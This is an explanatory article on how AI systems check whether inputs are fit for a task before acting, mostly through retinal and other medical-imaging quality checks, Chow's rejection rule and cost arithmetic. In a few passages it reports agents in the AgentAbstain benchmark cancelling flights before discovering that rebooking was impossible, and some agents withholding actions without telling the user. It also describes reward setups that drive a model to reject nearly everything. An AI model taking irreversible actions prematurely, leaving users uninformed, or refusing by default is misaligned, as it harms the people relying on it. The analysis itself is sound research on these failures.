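# Training AI systems to check whether their inputs are fit for the task before acting

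## What an input check decides and what its errors cost

An input check is the step in which an AI system decides, before doing its task, whether the input is good enough to proceed. The input can be an image, a document, an instruction, or the state of the software environment in which the system is about to act. If the input passes, the system produces a result or takes an action. If the input fails, the system abstains, which means it withholds the result or action and gives a reason or asks a question. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to papers from 1970, and the arithmetic used then to weigh errors still applies to medical software and software agents.

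Take a blurred retinal photograph. Diabetes can damage the retina, and clinics look for the damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, had staff at ten Danish general practices take such photographs and run them through commercial screening software. The software shows green for no disease, yellow or red for signs of it, and grey for insufficient image quality. It never showed grey. Two specialists who went through the same photographs found 18.6% of them ungradable, meaning too poor to support the diagnosis. (The study counted a photograph as ungradable if either specialist did. Going by their rate of agreement, both did for about 8%.)

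An input check can fail on scans from an unfamiliar machine. Laboratories either fix pathology tissue in formalin or freeze it, and archived slides sometimes carry the wrong label. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to tell the two types apart from a small preview image. Its accuracy was 89% on the scanner that supplied the training images, 81% on another scanner from the same maker, and 56% and 50% on scanners from two other makers. The last test set had equal numbers of both types, so 50% is no better than chance.

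The third case involves a language-model agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools and reading their output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models as agents in simulated environments. When a user asked them to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, agents cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, and then told the user. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

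None of this looks like a malfunction at the time. A green result looks the same whether or not the photograph was blurred, and the cancellation goes through without an error message.

### Adequate for what, and for which system

An input is adequate for a task if the system can use it to do that task to the required standard, so adequacy depends on the task as well as the input. If the next flight is full, the state of the booking system is adequate for "cancel my flight" but not for "move me to the next flight".

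Images that look better can be less fit for the task. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two kinds of liver CT scan. Three readers gave low-dose scans reconstructed by AI a mean quality score of 3.6 out of 5, and conventional standard-dose scans 3.4. But they found only 136 of 161 metastases (84.5%) on the AI-reconstructed scans, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the conventional ones. The two kinds of scan differed in both dose and reconstruction, so either could have caused the readers to miss more lesions. A check based on appearance would still have rated the worse scans for this task more highly, which is why imaging specialists also measure quality by how well readers perform the task.

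Whether an input is adequate also depends on the system. A pathologist would presumably have had little trouble with the slides from the other makers' scanners. Given one formalin-fixed and one frozen slide from the same unfamiliar scanner, the model still ranked them in the right order 72% of the time, which suggests that much of the problem was a cut-off that no longer suited the scores. Changing the model can therefore make an inadequate input adequate. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed with this in mind. It first turns a retinal scan into a map of tissues and then makes its diagnosis from the map, so only the mapping stage needs retraining for a new maker's scanner.

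### Doubt about the answer, and refusal of harm

A system can have good reasons to abstain other than an inadequate input, and it will respond in the wrong way if it confuses them with inadequacy. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, separates three reasons: the query may be unanswerable, the model may lack confidence in its response, or the query or response may conflict with human values. In the survey's formal version, answerability depends only on the input, so a system can assess it before doing any work, while confidence also depends on a draft response.

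Suppose a sharp, well-lit photograph shows a lesion on the border between two grades of disease, and the model gives 55% to one grade and 45% to the other. That may be a fair reading of a good image. A second opinion would be more useful than a new photograph, which would show the same lesion. If the photograph were blurred, the useful next step would be to take a new one. The model's uncertainty also can't replace an input check, because a bad input may not make the model uncertain. The Danish software returned green for 58 of the 62 ungradable photographs that entered the accuracy analysis.

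Hendrickx and colleagues make a related distinction between ambiguity rejection (the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer in this region) and novelty rejection (the input is too unlike the training data). The slides from an unfamiliar scanner are novel, and the borderline lesion is ambiguous. Blur fits the distinction less neatly because it removes the features that decide the answer, which makes the case ambiguous even for a model that saw thousands of blurred photographs in training.

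The survey also compares a separate filter in front of the model with a check that reads the model's output as well as its input. The filter works with any model, saves the compute of running it on inputs it can't handle, and makes clear why a result is missing. But it has no access to the model's mistakes, so it tends to reject less well.

Refusing harmful requests is even less like an input check. A request for help with a crime can be complete, unambiguous and feasible, whereas the traveller's request was innocent but could not be carried out. Liu and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure whether agents refuse malicious goals and leave out well-meant tasks that an agent should abandon halfway. There is no particular reason to expect that training an agent to refuse malicious goals will make it better at noticing that a flight is full.

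### Four outcomes

An input is adequate or inadequate, and the check accepts or rejects it. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compares a retinal screening system's quality check with human graders on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Punjab, India. The graders found 636 eyes gradable and 50 ungradable.

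| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate input | correct acceptance: 636 | false rejection: 0 |
| Inadequate input | false acceptance: 46 | correct rejection: 4 |

A false rejection is an adequate input that the check rejects, and a false acceptance is an inadequate input that it accepts. This check rejected none of the 636 adequate inputs and accepted 46 of the 50 inadequate ones, so its false rejection rate was 0% and its false acceptance rate was 92%. Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the system proceeds, here 682 of 686, or 99.4%.

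The check was right about 640 eyes (93.3%). That is only four more than a check that accepted every eye would have got right (636, or 92.7%).

An always-accept check gets every case in the upper row of the table right and every case in the lower row wrong, and an always-reject check does the reverse. A test that draws all its cases from one row cannot distinguish a good check from one that always gives the right answer for that row, and a test dominated by one row (like the 686 eyes) barely can. Liu and colleagues address this by pairing each task on which an agent should act with a version on which it should abstain. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other, so it earns no credit when the score requires both halves of a pair to be correct.

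Real systems come close to these extremes. The Danish software was in effect an always-accept check. On the stricter side, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a deep-learning system in Thailand rejected 8% to 39% of images on quality. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that the model's quality thresholds did not suit the images that clinics with few resources could produce. Rejection rates alone do not show how many of the rejections were false.

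Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, compared a strict system, IDx-DR, and a lenient one, RetCAD, on the same 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. IDx-DR rejected 438 patients (25.5%) because of image quality, and another 133 had no images or an incomplete set, so 66.7% of patients got a result. RetCAD flagged 120 patients (about 7%) but still gave a score to everyone with an image. IDx-DR found 90.2% of the patients with more than mild disease among those it accepted, but 52.7% among all patients, because 130 of the 313 people with such disease got no result.

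Whether the strict check is worse depends on what happens to the people it turns away. If the clinic sends all of them to an ophthalmologist, IDx-DR leads to 900 referrals and misses 2 severe cases, while RetCAD leads to 369 referrals and misses 13. The strict system thus catches 11 more severe cases with 531 more referrals, or about 48 extra referrals for each extra case. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quality checks, because the systems also differ in how readily they report disease. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered RetCAD's cut-off for referral, it also missed only 2 severe cases, with 766 referrals.

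### Chow's rule

Choosing between strict and lenient takes prices. Let C be the cost of a wrong result and d the cost of a rejection, and let a right result cost nothing. If the chance of error on this input is e, then proceeding costs e × C on average and rejecting costs d. Rejecting is cheaper when e × C is greater than d, that is, when

e > d/C.

This is called Chow's rule, after Chow, who wrote one of the 1970 papers. If a retake costs 1 and a wrong result costs 20, the system should reject whenever the chance of error is above 5%. The expected cost of proceeding is 0.8 at a 4% chance of error, which is less than the cost of a retake, and 2 at a 10% chance, which is more. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error to 1 and states the rule for any number of possible answers: reject when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 minus the cost of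 rejection. In the example, that cost is 1/20, so the most likely answer needs a probability above 95%. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time, so the system should never reject if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error.

The literature on language models usually puts the same rule as a score: +1 for a right answer, minus L for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining. With a chance q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) × L on average. That is more than the zero for abstaining when

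q > L/(1 + L).

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses L = 4.5 as an example, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 82%. Setting L = 19 raises that threshold to 95%, as in the retake. Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0, where a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The paper cites an argument by Kalai and others that this way of grading is part of why language models make things up.

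Such scores are also used in training. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples that demonstrate the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning has the model produce outputs, scores each one with a number called the reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Wen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on examples of abstention can make models abstain too much. Che and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with the +1, −L, 0 reward can, under certain conditions, lead the model to reject nearly everything, which is called collapse to rejection.

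Chow's rule depends on an accurate estimate of e. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. So a builder has to measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, before trusting a threshold of 5%.

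The rule uses the chance that the result will be wrong, but most input checks estimate the chance that the input is inadequate. The two differ because a system can get an inadequate input right by luck and an adequate one wrong. Suppose d/C is 5% and the system errs on 1% of adequate inputs and 30% of inadequate ones. If a is the chance that this input is inadequate, the chance of error is 0.30 × a + 0.01 × (1 − a), which passes 5% when a passes about 14%. The rejection threshold on the check's score should then be about 14% rather than 5%.

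Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the Danish data, the software was wrong on 4 of the 62 ungradable photographs (6.5%) and 32 of the 274 gradable ones (11.7%). If all errors counted equally, the check should reject the gradable photographs first. But 29 of those 32 errors were false alarms, each of which sends a patient to a specialist unnecessarily. The software missed disease in 2 of the 62 ungradable photographs (3.2%) and 3 of the 274 gradable ones (1.1%). These rates are very rough, because only 19 photographs in the analysis came from diseased eyes. The direction makes sense, though, because software that looks for lesions in a blurred photograph finds none, which is usually the right answer since most eyes are healthy.

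The rule can also use a separate penalty for each kind of error. It multiplies the probability of each error by its penalty, adds the results, and rejects the input if the total exceeds d, the penalty for rejecting. Suppose a missed case has a penalty of 200, and a false alarm or a rejection has a penalty of 5. At the Danish rates, the average penalty is about 6.6 for accepting an ungradable photograph and about 2.7 for accepting a gradable one, so the rule rejects only the ungradable ones.

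### When a check pays for itself

Chow's rule assumes that an estimate of e is already available. Getting one takes extra work, such as running a second model or making another tool call, and for some systems the estimate is not worth that work.

Let a wrong action cost 100, any rejection 5, and each run of the check 1. The check catches 90% of inadequate inputs and rejects 2% of adequate ones. To keep it simple, every inadequate input that gets through leads to a wrong action, and every adequate one to a right action. Now take 1,000 inputs of which 5% are inadequate:

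- The check catches 45 of the 50 inadequate inputs. Each catch replaces a cost of 100 with a cost of 5, which saves 4,275 in total.
- It rejects 19 of the 950 adequate inputs, at a cost of 95.
- Running it 1,000 times costs 1,000.

The net gain is 3,180, or about 3.2 per input. If only 1% of inputs are inadequate, the check catches 9 and saves 855, while false rejections cost 99 and running it still costs 1,000. The result is a loss of 244, or about 0.24 per input. In general, with a share p of inadequate inputs, the gain per input is

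0.90 × 95 × p − 0.02 × 5 × (1 − p) − 1,

which crosses zero at p of about 1.3%.

That compares the check with accepting everything. A builder could also reject everything, for instance by sending every case to a person at a cost of 5, and the average costs per input then look like this:

| Inadequate inputs | Accept everything | Reject everything | Use the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
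| 5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.82 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 5.00 | 2.54 |
| 30% | 30.00 | 5.00 | 5.42 |

The check is the cheapest option between about 1.3% and 27%. It is worth most at 5%, where the two constant policies cost the same and a builder without a check would have no reason to prefer either. (It is no accident that 5% is also d/C.)

When 1% of inputs are inadequate, the check produces a net loss only because of the overhead of running it. About 31% of the inputs it rejects are inadequate, far above the 5% at which rejection is worthwhile. Before overhead, the check saves about 0.76 per input, so it would be worth running if the overhead were 0.5. For an agent, the overhead may be one read-only lookup of available seats, while the mistake it could prevent is an irreversible cancellation. A check can then be worthwhile even when bad cases are quite rare.

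The share of inadequate inputs varies a lot between sites, so a builder should measure it where the system will run. Duggal and colleagues found that 3.2% of eyes were ungradable when they first tested the software and 7.3% at the health centre. Krogh and colleagues found that 18.6% of photographs were ungradable. All three rates are above the break-even point of 1.3%, but that figure assumes a check that catches 90% of bad inputs. The check in Punjab caught 8% of them. At the prices above, it would lose about 0.45 per input even if 7.3% of eyes were ungradable and it made no false rejections.

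### What can follow a rejection

How much harm a rejection does depends on what happens next. For an image, the obvious step is to retake it, as the Danish protocol required whenever staff or software found a photograph insufficient. If an instruction is unclear or contradictory, the system can ask the user. An agent can often gather the missing evidence itself, for example by looking up seats before it cancels anything. Any system can also hand the case over to a person. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients in a Thai national screening programme were referred, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Liu and colleagues describe a similar proposal for agents by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call when a specification, a verification or an authorisation is missing.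 The agent then asks, runs a limited verification or hands over.

The system has to state its reason, because the reason determines which of these steps makes sense. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs in which an agent should have abstained, it withheld the action without declining or asking anything. This caused no direct harm, but it left the user with no information for deciding what to do next.

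The threshold also changes when a rejection can lead to more than one step. The 5% threshold in the retake example assumed that a retake always works. If it works with probability s, and the patient otherwise needs a referral at a cost of 5, a rejection costs 1 + 5 × (1 − s). At s = 60% that is 3, and if a wrong result still costs 20, the system should reject above 15% instead of 5%. A referral without a retake costs 5, so retaking first makes sense only if it works more than 20% of the time. Of the 50 ungradable eyes in Punjab, 21 had cataracts, which cloud every photograph, so for those patients a retake mostly adds 1 to the cost of the referral.

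## Checking the quality of medical images

To build a quality check for medical images, developers first decide what an image must show for the diagnosis. They then obtain labels that mark images as adequate or inadequate, train a model on those labels, and run the model while staff can still retake the image. Training is the most routine step, and the choice of labels largely determines which images the model will reject.

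### What the diagnosis needs from the image

The English screening programme for diabetic eye disease judges whether a photograph is adequate by what is visible in it. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* applied the programme's criteria, which require two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The whole disc must be more than two disc diameters from the edge of the image, with fine vessels visible on its surface. The other is centred on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. Its centre must also be more than two disc diameters from the edge, with vessels visible within one disc diameter of it. A photograph with a dark corner can meet these criteria, but one that cuts off the macula fails even if it is sharp.

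Programmes have different standards for what counts as a gradable image, which makes their ungradable rates hard to compare. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues required at least 80% visibility and a clear view of the vessels up to their third branching. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) screened outpatients at a hospital in Liberia and counted only the top grade on a three-grade scale as gradable. The Danish quality controllers also used three grades, but they accepted the middle one, which was for images with minor flaws.

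Sometimes the disease itself spoils the photograph. Advanced diabetic eye disease can cause bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, and the blood hides the retina. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* required 90% of the vessels to be identifiable, but made an exception for such bleeding and for scar tissue. In the English programme, if an inadequate photograph still shows disease serious enough for referral, the graders record the disease and refer the patient. Software that discards inadequate images before running the diagnostic model can't follow that rule. It could instead run the model on rejected images and act only on positive results, because a blurred photograph can show disease but can't reliably rule it out.

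### General quality scores

The easiest labels to obtain are general scores of image quality. Some are readers' ratings from poor to excellent, and others are computed from the pixels. Neither kind measures whether the image can answer a particular clinical question.

Delfino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a brain scan to which they added an artificial lesion. They reconstructed the scan from reduced data, as scanners do to save time, at fourfold and eightfold speed-ups, using both a conventional method and a neural network at each. The lesion was visible in both fourfold images but had disappeared from both eightfold ones. The conventional eightfold image was so plainly poor that a radiologist would have allowed for its flaws, but the network's looked good enough for a diagnosis. The network's eightfold image also had a lower root mean squared error (a measure of how far the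 pixels differ from the original) than the conventional fourfold image. A check trained on that measure would therefore rate an image missing the lesion above one that showed it.

The liver scans from the previous section show the same thing in real patients. Readers missed more metastases on the AI-reconstructed scans than on the conventional ones, even though the average signal-to-noise ratio in the metastases was higher (4.2 versus 3.5).

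General scores are still used because measuring how well readers perform a task requires several readers and an agreed right answer for every image. Delfino and colleagues also warn that the result may hold only for the task and scanner settings tested.

### Expert judgements of "gradable"

A compromise is to ask people who read such images for a living whether they could make the diagnosis from each one. This ties the label to the task but requires an opinion on every image, and these opinions sometimes differ. The two Danish quality controllers agreed on 89.2% of photographs, and two optometrists in Liberia agreed on 106 of 120 (88.3%).

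Those two rates look alike, but the Danish one is a good deal worse. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement corrected for chance was 0.53 in Denmark and 0.81 in Liberia, which implies chance agreement of about 77% and 39%. Most of the Danish photographs were gradable, so two people who nearly always answered "gradable" would have agreed most of the time even without examining them. The Liberian optometrists chose among three grades, and their answers must have been more evenly spread.

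The rule for settling disagreements therefore matters a lot. Krogh and colleagues counted every disputed photograph as ungradable, which more than doubled the ungradable rate compared with counting only those that both controllers rejected. In Punjab and Liberia, a senior specialist decided. Some datasets have only one grader, so there are no disagreements to settle, but a model trained on the labels learns that one person's standard of quality. For *Reproduction study using public data*, one author who was not an ophthalmologist labelled all the images, on the assumption that non-experts can judge quality reliably.

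Even with better graders, the label would still record whether a person could make the diagnosis, but software will be making it and may have trouble with different images than a person would.

### Task amenability

Saeed, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning image quality assessment by reinforcing task amenable data selection*, instead judged an image's quality by how well the diagnostic model did on it, a property they call task amenability. They worked with 6,712 ultrasound images from 259 prostate patients. The model's two tasks were deciding whether the prostate was in the image and outlining it.

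The method trains two networks together. The task model f looks at an image x and predicts the answer y. The controller h gives the image a score h(x) between 0 and 1. If L is the task model's error on an image, the controller's objective is to

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) × h(x),

subject to the average of h(x) being at least c, where c > 0.

Errors count in proportion to the score, so the controller gains by giving low scores to images on which the task model does badly. The task model minimises its own error under the same weights, so it learns mostly from images with high scores. Each network's best setting depends on the other's, which is why they have to train together. Training repeats four steps:

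1. The controller scores a batch of training images, and a random draw accepts each image with a probability equal to its score.
2. The task model trains on the accepted images.
3. The task model runs on a separate validation set, and its performance there becomes the controller's reward.
4. After a series of such rounds, reinforcement learning adjusts the controller towards selections that earned more reward.

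### What stops the controller from rejecting nearly everything

Only the constraint in the objective prevents the controller from scoring every image 0. Errors can't be negative, so the lowest possible weighted average error is zero, and without the constraint a controller could reach it by giving every image that score.

If four images have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, scoring the first three 1 and the last 0 gives a weighted average error of 0.10. Scoring all four at 0.1 gives 0.03, which counts as better because it is lower, even though it doesn't distinguish between the images. If the average score must be at least 0.75, the best choice is to reject the fourth image and keep the others.

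However, the objective only asks for c to be above zero, and the published algorithm contains no step that enforces the constraint. In practice, then, the protection has to come from the reward, and Saeed and colleagues tried three:

- **Clean validation set.** The reward is average performance on validation images that people have already judged suitable. The controller's scores have no effect on which validation images count. If it accepts only a few easy training images, the task model learns too little, does badly on the validation set, and the reward falls.
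- **Selective.** The controller ranks the validation images, and the reward is average performance after dropping a fixed share, such as 5%. The controller influences which images drop out but not how many. (The printed definition sorts the scores from high to low and drops the first ones, which would remove the best images. The intended order must be the reverse.)
- **Weighted.** The reward is minus the sum of error times score, divided by the number of validation images. As printed, this has the same loophole as the four-image example, because low scores for everything raise the reward.

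A follow-up paper, *Image quality assessment by overlapping task-specific and task-agnostic measures* (Saeed, Yan and colleagues, 2022), argues that using a validation set discourages extreme choices, such as valuing one image highly and all the others hardly at all, because the task model has to generalise. This is convincing for the first two rewards but less so for the weighted one, where the controller can give low scores to the validation images on which the task model fails to generalise. The weighted runs evidently did not collapse, since their scores were useful, but the published formula doesn't explain why.

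As a further safeguard after training, the researchers chose what share of test images to reject instead of leaving this to the controller. They sorted the images by score and removed the lowest 5% or 15%, so uniformly low scores would not have increased the number rejected. A clinic that checks one image at a time can't sort a whole test set, so it has to convert the chosen share into a fixed rejection threshold beforehand.

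### What the ultrasound results show

The test set had 1,000 images from 38 patients who appeared in neither the training nor the validation set. The Dice score in the table measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Reward | Prostate present: accuracy, 5% rejected | Outline: Dice, 15% rejected | Kappa with human quality labels (present / outline) |
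|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, nothing rejected | 0.897 | 0.815 | – |
| Clean validation set | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| Weighted | 0.926 | 0.893 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Selective | 0.913 | 0.865 | 0.30 / 0.37 |

The first row covers all 1,000 images and the other rows only the accepted ones, so part of the gain comes from leaving out hard images. If the task model had not improved, an accuracy of 93.5% would mean it got about 41 of the 50 rejected images wrong. Rejecting 50 images at random would have removed about 5 errors. Whether or not the model improved, the controller did better than random rejection.

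Controllers trained with the clean and weighted rewards performed about equally well, with no statistically significant difference on either task. The weighted controller was trained without the human quality labels and agreed with them much less than the clean one did. A controller can therefore reject a noticeably different set of images from the one people would reject and lose little or nothing in performance.

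For most of the methods, performance peaked and then fell as the researchers rejected more images. With the clean reward, accuracy peaked at 5% rejected and the Dice score at 20%. This shouldn't happen if the scores ranked images correctly by difficulty across the whole range. The 2021 paper mentions overfitting as a possible cause but doesn't settle the question. Such scores are probably reliable for picking out the worst few percent of images, but not much beyond that.

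The method needs no quality labels, but it still needs correct answers for the task itself, and those can be expensive. In *Adaptable image quality assessment using meta-reinforcement learning of task amenability*, Saeed, Fu and colleagues (2021) first trained both networks on labels from three non-expert researchers, then adapted them with labels that a urologist had reviewed. Using about 20% of the 5,521 expert-labelled images (1,087) for the first task and 30% (1,634) for the second gave results that were not statistically different from those of a system trained on all of them.

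### Bad pictures and hard patients

A controller trained this way rejects images the task model gets wrong, which can happen even when the image quality is good. In their 2022 paper, Saeed and colleagues moved to a harder task, outlining prostate tumours on magnetic resonance scans from 850 patients. The controller rejected some scans with visible defects, but also some clean scans in which the tumour was very small or barely stood out from the tissue around it. A new scan would show the same hard-to-see tumour, so these patients need a second reader or a biopsy instead.

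To separate the two groups, the researchers trained a second controller without reference to tumours. Its task model only compressed and reconstructed each scan, which tends to work poorly on noise or unusual artefacts. The two controllers' choices were essentially unrelated, with a kappa below 0.001. Rejecting 10% of scans by general quality raised the Dice score from 0.354 to 0.367, compared with 0.415 when rejecting by effect on the task. The task model trained alongside the task-based controller already scored 0.375 on all the scans, so about a third of the larger gain was present before any were rejected.

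They then mixed the two signals, with a weight φ (phi) on the task:

reward = φ × (task performance, relative to its recent average) + (1 − φ) × (general quality score).

With φ at 0.90, the Dice score after rejecting 10% of scans was 0.388, lower than with the task signal alone. But in the paper's examples, the system gave the lowest scores to scans with defects in the region that mattered, higher scores to clean scans of difficult tumours, and the highest to scans with defects away from the tumour. This order is more useful for deciding which scans to retake, even though performance on the accepted scans is somewhat lower.

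There is little evidence that the general controller finds real defects. An experienced radiologist reviewed 20 cases without knowing the controller's scores. Of the 12 that the controller had rated low, the radiologist found significant quality problems in 3, minor ones unlikely to affect the diagnosis in 6, and little wrong with the other 3.

### Multimodal models as quality judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text, so a clinic could ask one to rate a scan's quality without labeling images or training a model. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026), in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, tested 16 open models this way, five of them built for medicine. The models rated seven kinds of images, including chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated both clean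 versions and versions damaged in seven ways at five strengths.

Average ratings of the same clean images ranged from 1.5 for one model to 4.0 for another, so a rule such as "reject anything below 3" would probably reject most clean images rated by the first model but few rated by the second. Pixelation lowered ratings by 20.6% on average, while changes in brightness lowered them by only 0.8%. Some models rated damaged mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones.

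In a second experiment, the researchers left the images clean and added a remark about where they came from. Mentioning a world-class institution raised ratings by 17.2% on average, and mentioning an old device lowered them by 14.7%. The largest changes were a rise of 95.6% for one model and a fall of 37.7% for another. A remark about the hospital moved the average rating nearly as much as pixelating the image did. Unless the builder keeps such details out of the prompt, a rural clinic with an old camera could have more of its photographs rejected than a famous hospital with identical ones.

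The test can't show how far the ratings should have fallen, because nobody measured whether the damaged images would still have supported a diagnosis. Ratings that don't change with brightness may therefore be wrong or may be correct. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and none was a leading proprietary system. Ouaari and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, MedQ-Bench, in which models answered structured questions about image defects and showed what they call preliminary perceptual abilities. For now, the case is weak for using such a model as an input check without calibrating it against human or task-based labels.

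### Checking while the patient is still there

A quality model is most useful while the patient is still at the camera, when staff can retake a poor image. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* describes DeepDR, a system that gave immediate feedback on image quality as 1,294 people over 65 were photographed. It flagged 1,487 of the 5,176 initial images (28.7%) for artefacts, lack of clarity or a badly placed field of view. Staff retook each flagged image only once, because the flash makes the pupil contract and further attempts get harder. Of the retakes, 1,065 (71.6%) were adequate, which left 422 inadequate images, or 8.2% of the total.

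Replacing the flagged images with new ones also raised the system's sensitivity for mild disease (the share of cases it found) from 78.5% to 87.6%. With the penalties from the earlier retake example, a success rate of 71.6% brings the average penalty for a rejection to about 2.4, so the system should reject when the chance of error is above about 12%.

Retakes are practical only when the system responds quickly. The camera in Liberia analysed each image on the device in about 5 seconds, and the Danish software took about 15. In the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues studied, uploading an image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. That delay makes a second attempt hard to fit in when dozens of people are waiting.

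Preventing bad images can also take less work than catching them. Duggal and colleagues blame uncontrolled lighting and power problems for a 26% rate of ungradable images. They set up dark rooms where patients sat for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen, reinforced the equipment, and made the seating easier to adjust. They report that such measures raised the gradable share to 95.6%.

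### A strict check in Thailand and a lax one in Punjab

The system that Beede and colleagues studied in Thailand was trained on high-quality photographs and designed to reject any below a quality threshold. Nurses in the eleven clinics were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or a free day. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they believed a rejected photograph showed no disease, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. The Google team's ideas for fixing this included letting nurses decide borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

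The later Thai programme, described in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, still referred patients whose images were ungradable, but it also had regional retina specialists review every image as a safeguard. The study enrolled only people with at least one eye that staff could photograph, so it left out the patients for whom a quality check matters most. A commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists among the advantages of software that it can judge more objectively which images are ungradable. That is a reasonable hope given how often human graders disagree, but a check can be consistent and still useless, as with the Danish software that treated every photograph alike.

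The check in Moga, the district of Punjab where Duggal and colleagues worked, made the opposite error, passing 46 of the 50 ungradable eyes (a specificity of 8%). The paper gives a kappa of 0.69 for gradability, but the value calculated from its counts is about 0.14.

The researchers had a warning before the deployment, when they compared three products on 500 eyes. Graders found 16 of the eyes ungradable, but the product the researchers later installed accepted all 500. They chose it because it was clearly the most accurate of the three at detecting disease, and the company then retrained it on disease grades and referral rules. Anyone buying such a system should ask for the quality check's results separately, on a test set with enough ungradable images to show whether the check works.

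The problem in Thailand surfaced quickly because every rejection annoyed a nurse and wasted a patient's morning. In Moga, a wrongly accepted photograph produced an ordinary-looking result, so nobody found the problem until graders reviewed all 686 eyes.

### Who gets rejected

The Liberian study shows how much an ungradable rate depends on who is counted. Sam and colleagues enrolled 1,589 adults at a general outpatient department. The camera's software labelled each photograph sufficient or insufficient, and staff retook insufficient ones up to twice. The researchers then excluded 232 people whose eye conditions made a usable photograph impossible. Dense cataract, a clouding of the lens, accounted for 203 of them, including 5 who also had a growth across the eye's surface. Graders found no gradable eye in 159 of the remaining 1,357 people.

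| Group | No gradable eye | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final cohort | 159 of 1,357 | 11.7% |
| Final cohort plus the 232 excluded | 391 of 1,589 | 24.6% |
| Final cohort, known diabetes | 28 of 80 | 35.0% |
| Final cohort, no known diabetes | 131 of 1,277 | 10.3% |

The published failure rate is 11.7%, but about a quarter of the adults who came for a photograph left without a usable one. Among people known to have diabetes, the group the test is meant for, the rate was more than a third even after the exclusions. They were older (59 on average, against 44 for the whole cohort), which may explain part of the gap. Graders judged whether the photographs were usable, and the study did not test how well the camera's own check agreed with them.

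Rejecting images can burden people who are already ill the most, as happens with cataract. The check is right to reject these patients' photographs, but a retake rarely helps, so they have to travel to an eye clinic, while someone with clear eyes gets an answer in minutes. The exclusions also hide the link between cataract and rejection in the final figures. In the final Liberian cohort, cataract was no more common among people without a gradable eye (5.7%) than among the rest (5.9%), because the dense cataracts had already been excluded.

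Leaving out the rejected patients also makes the diagnosis look better. The Liberian system found 10 of the 11 people with disease serious enough for referral, but all 11 had at least one gradable eye. Eight of them were among the 52 known diabetics with a gradable eye, a rate of about 15%. If the 28 known diabetics without a gradable eye had disease at the same rate, there would be about four more cases, and the system would have found roughly 10 of 15. A later examination with widened pupils did find disease in at least one person whose photographs had been ungradable. Similarly, the Danish software's sensitivity rose from 73.7% to 80.0% when Krogh and colleagues dropped the ungradable photographs, but 20 of the 183 patients then had no result. In the German comparison of two retinal systems, disease was more common among patients who got no result from the strict system (23%) than among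 those who got one (16%).

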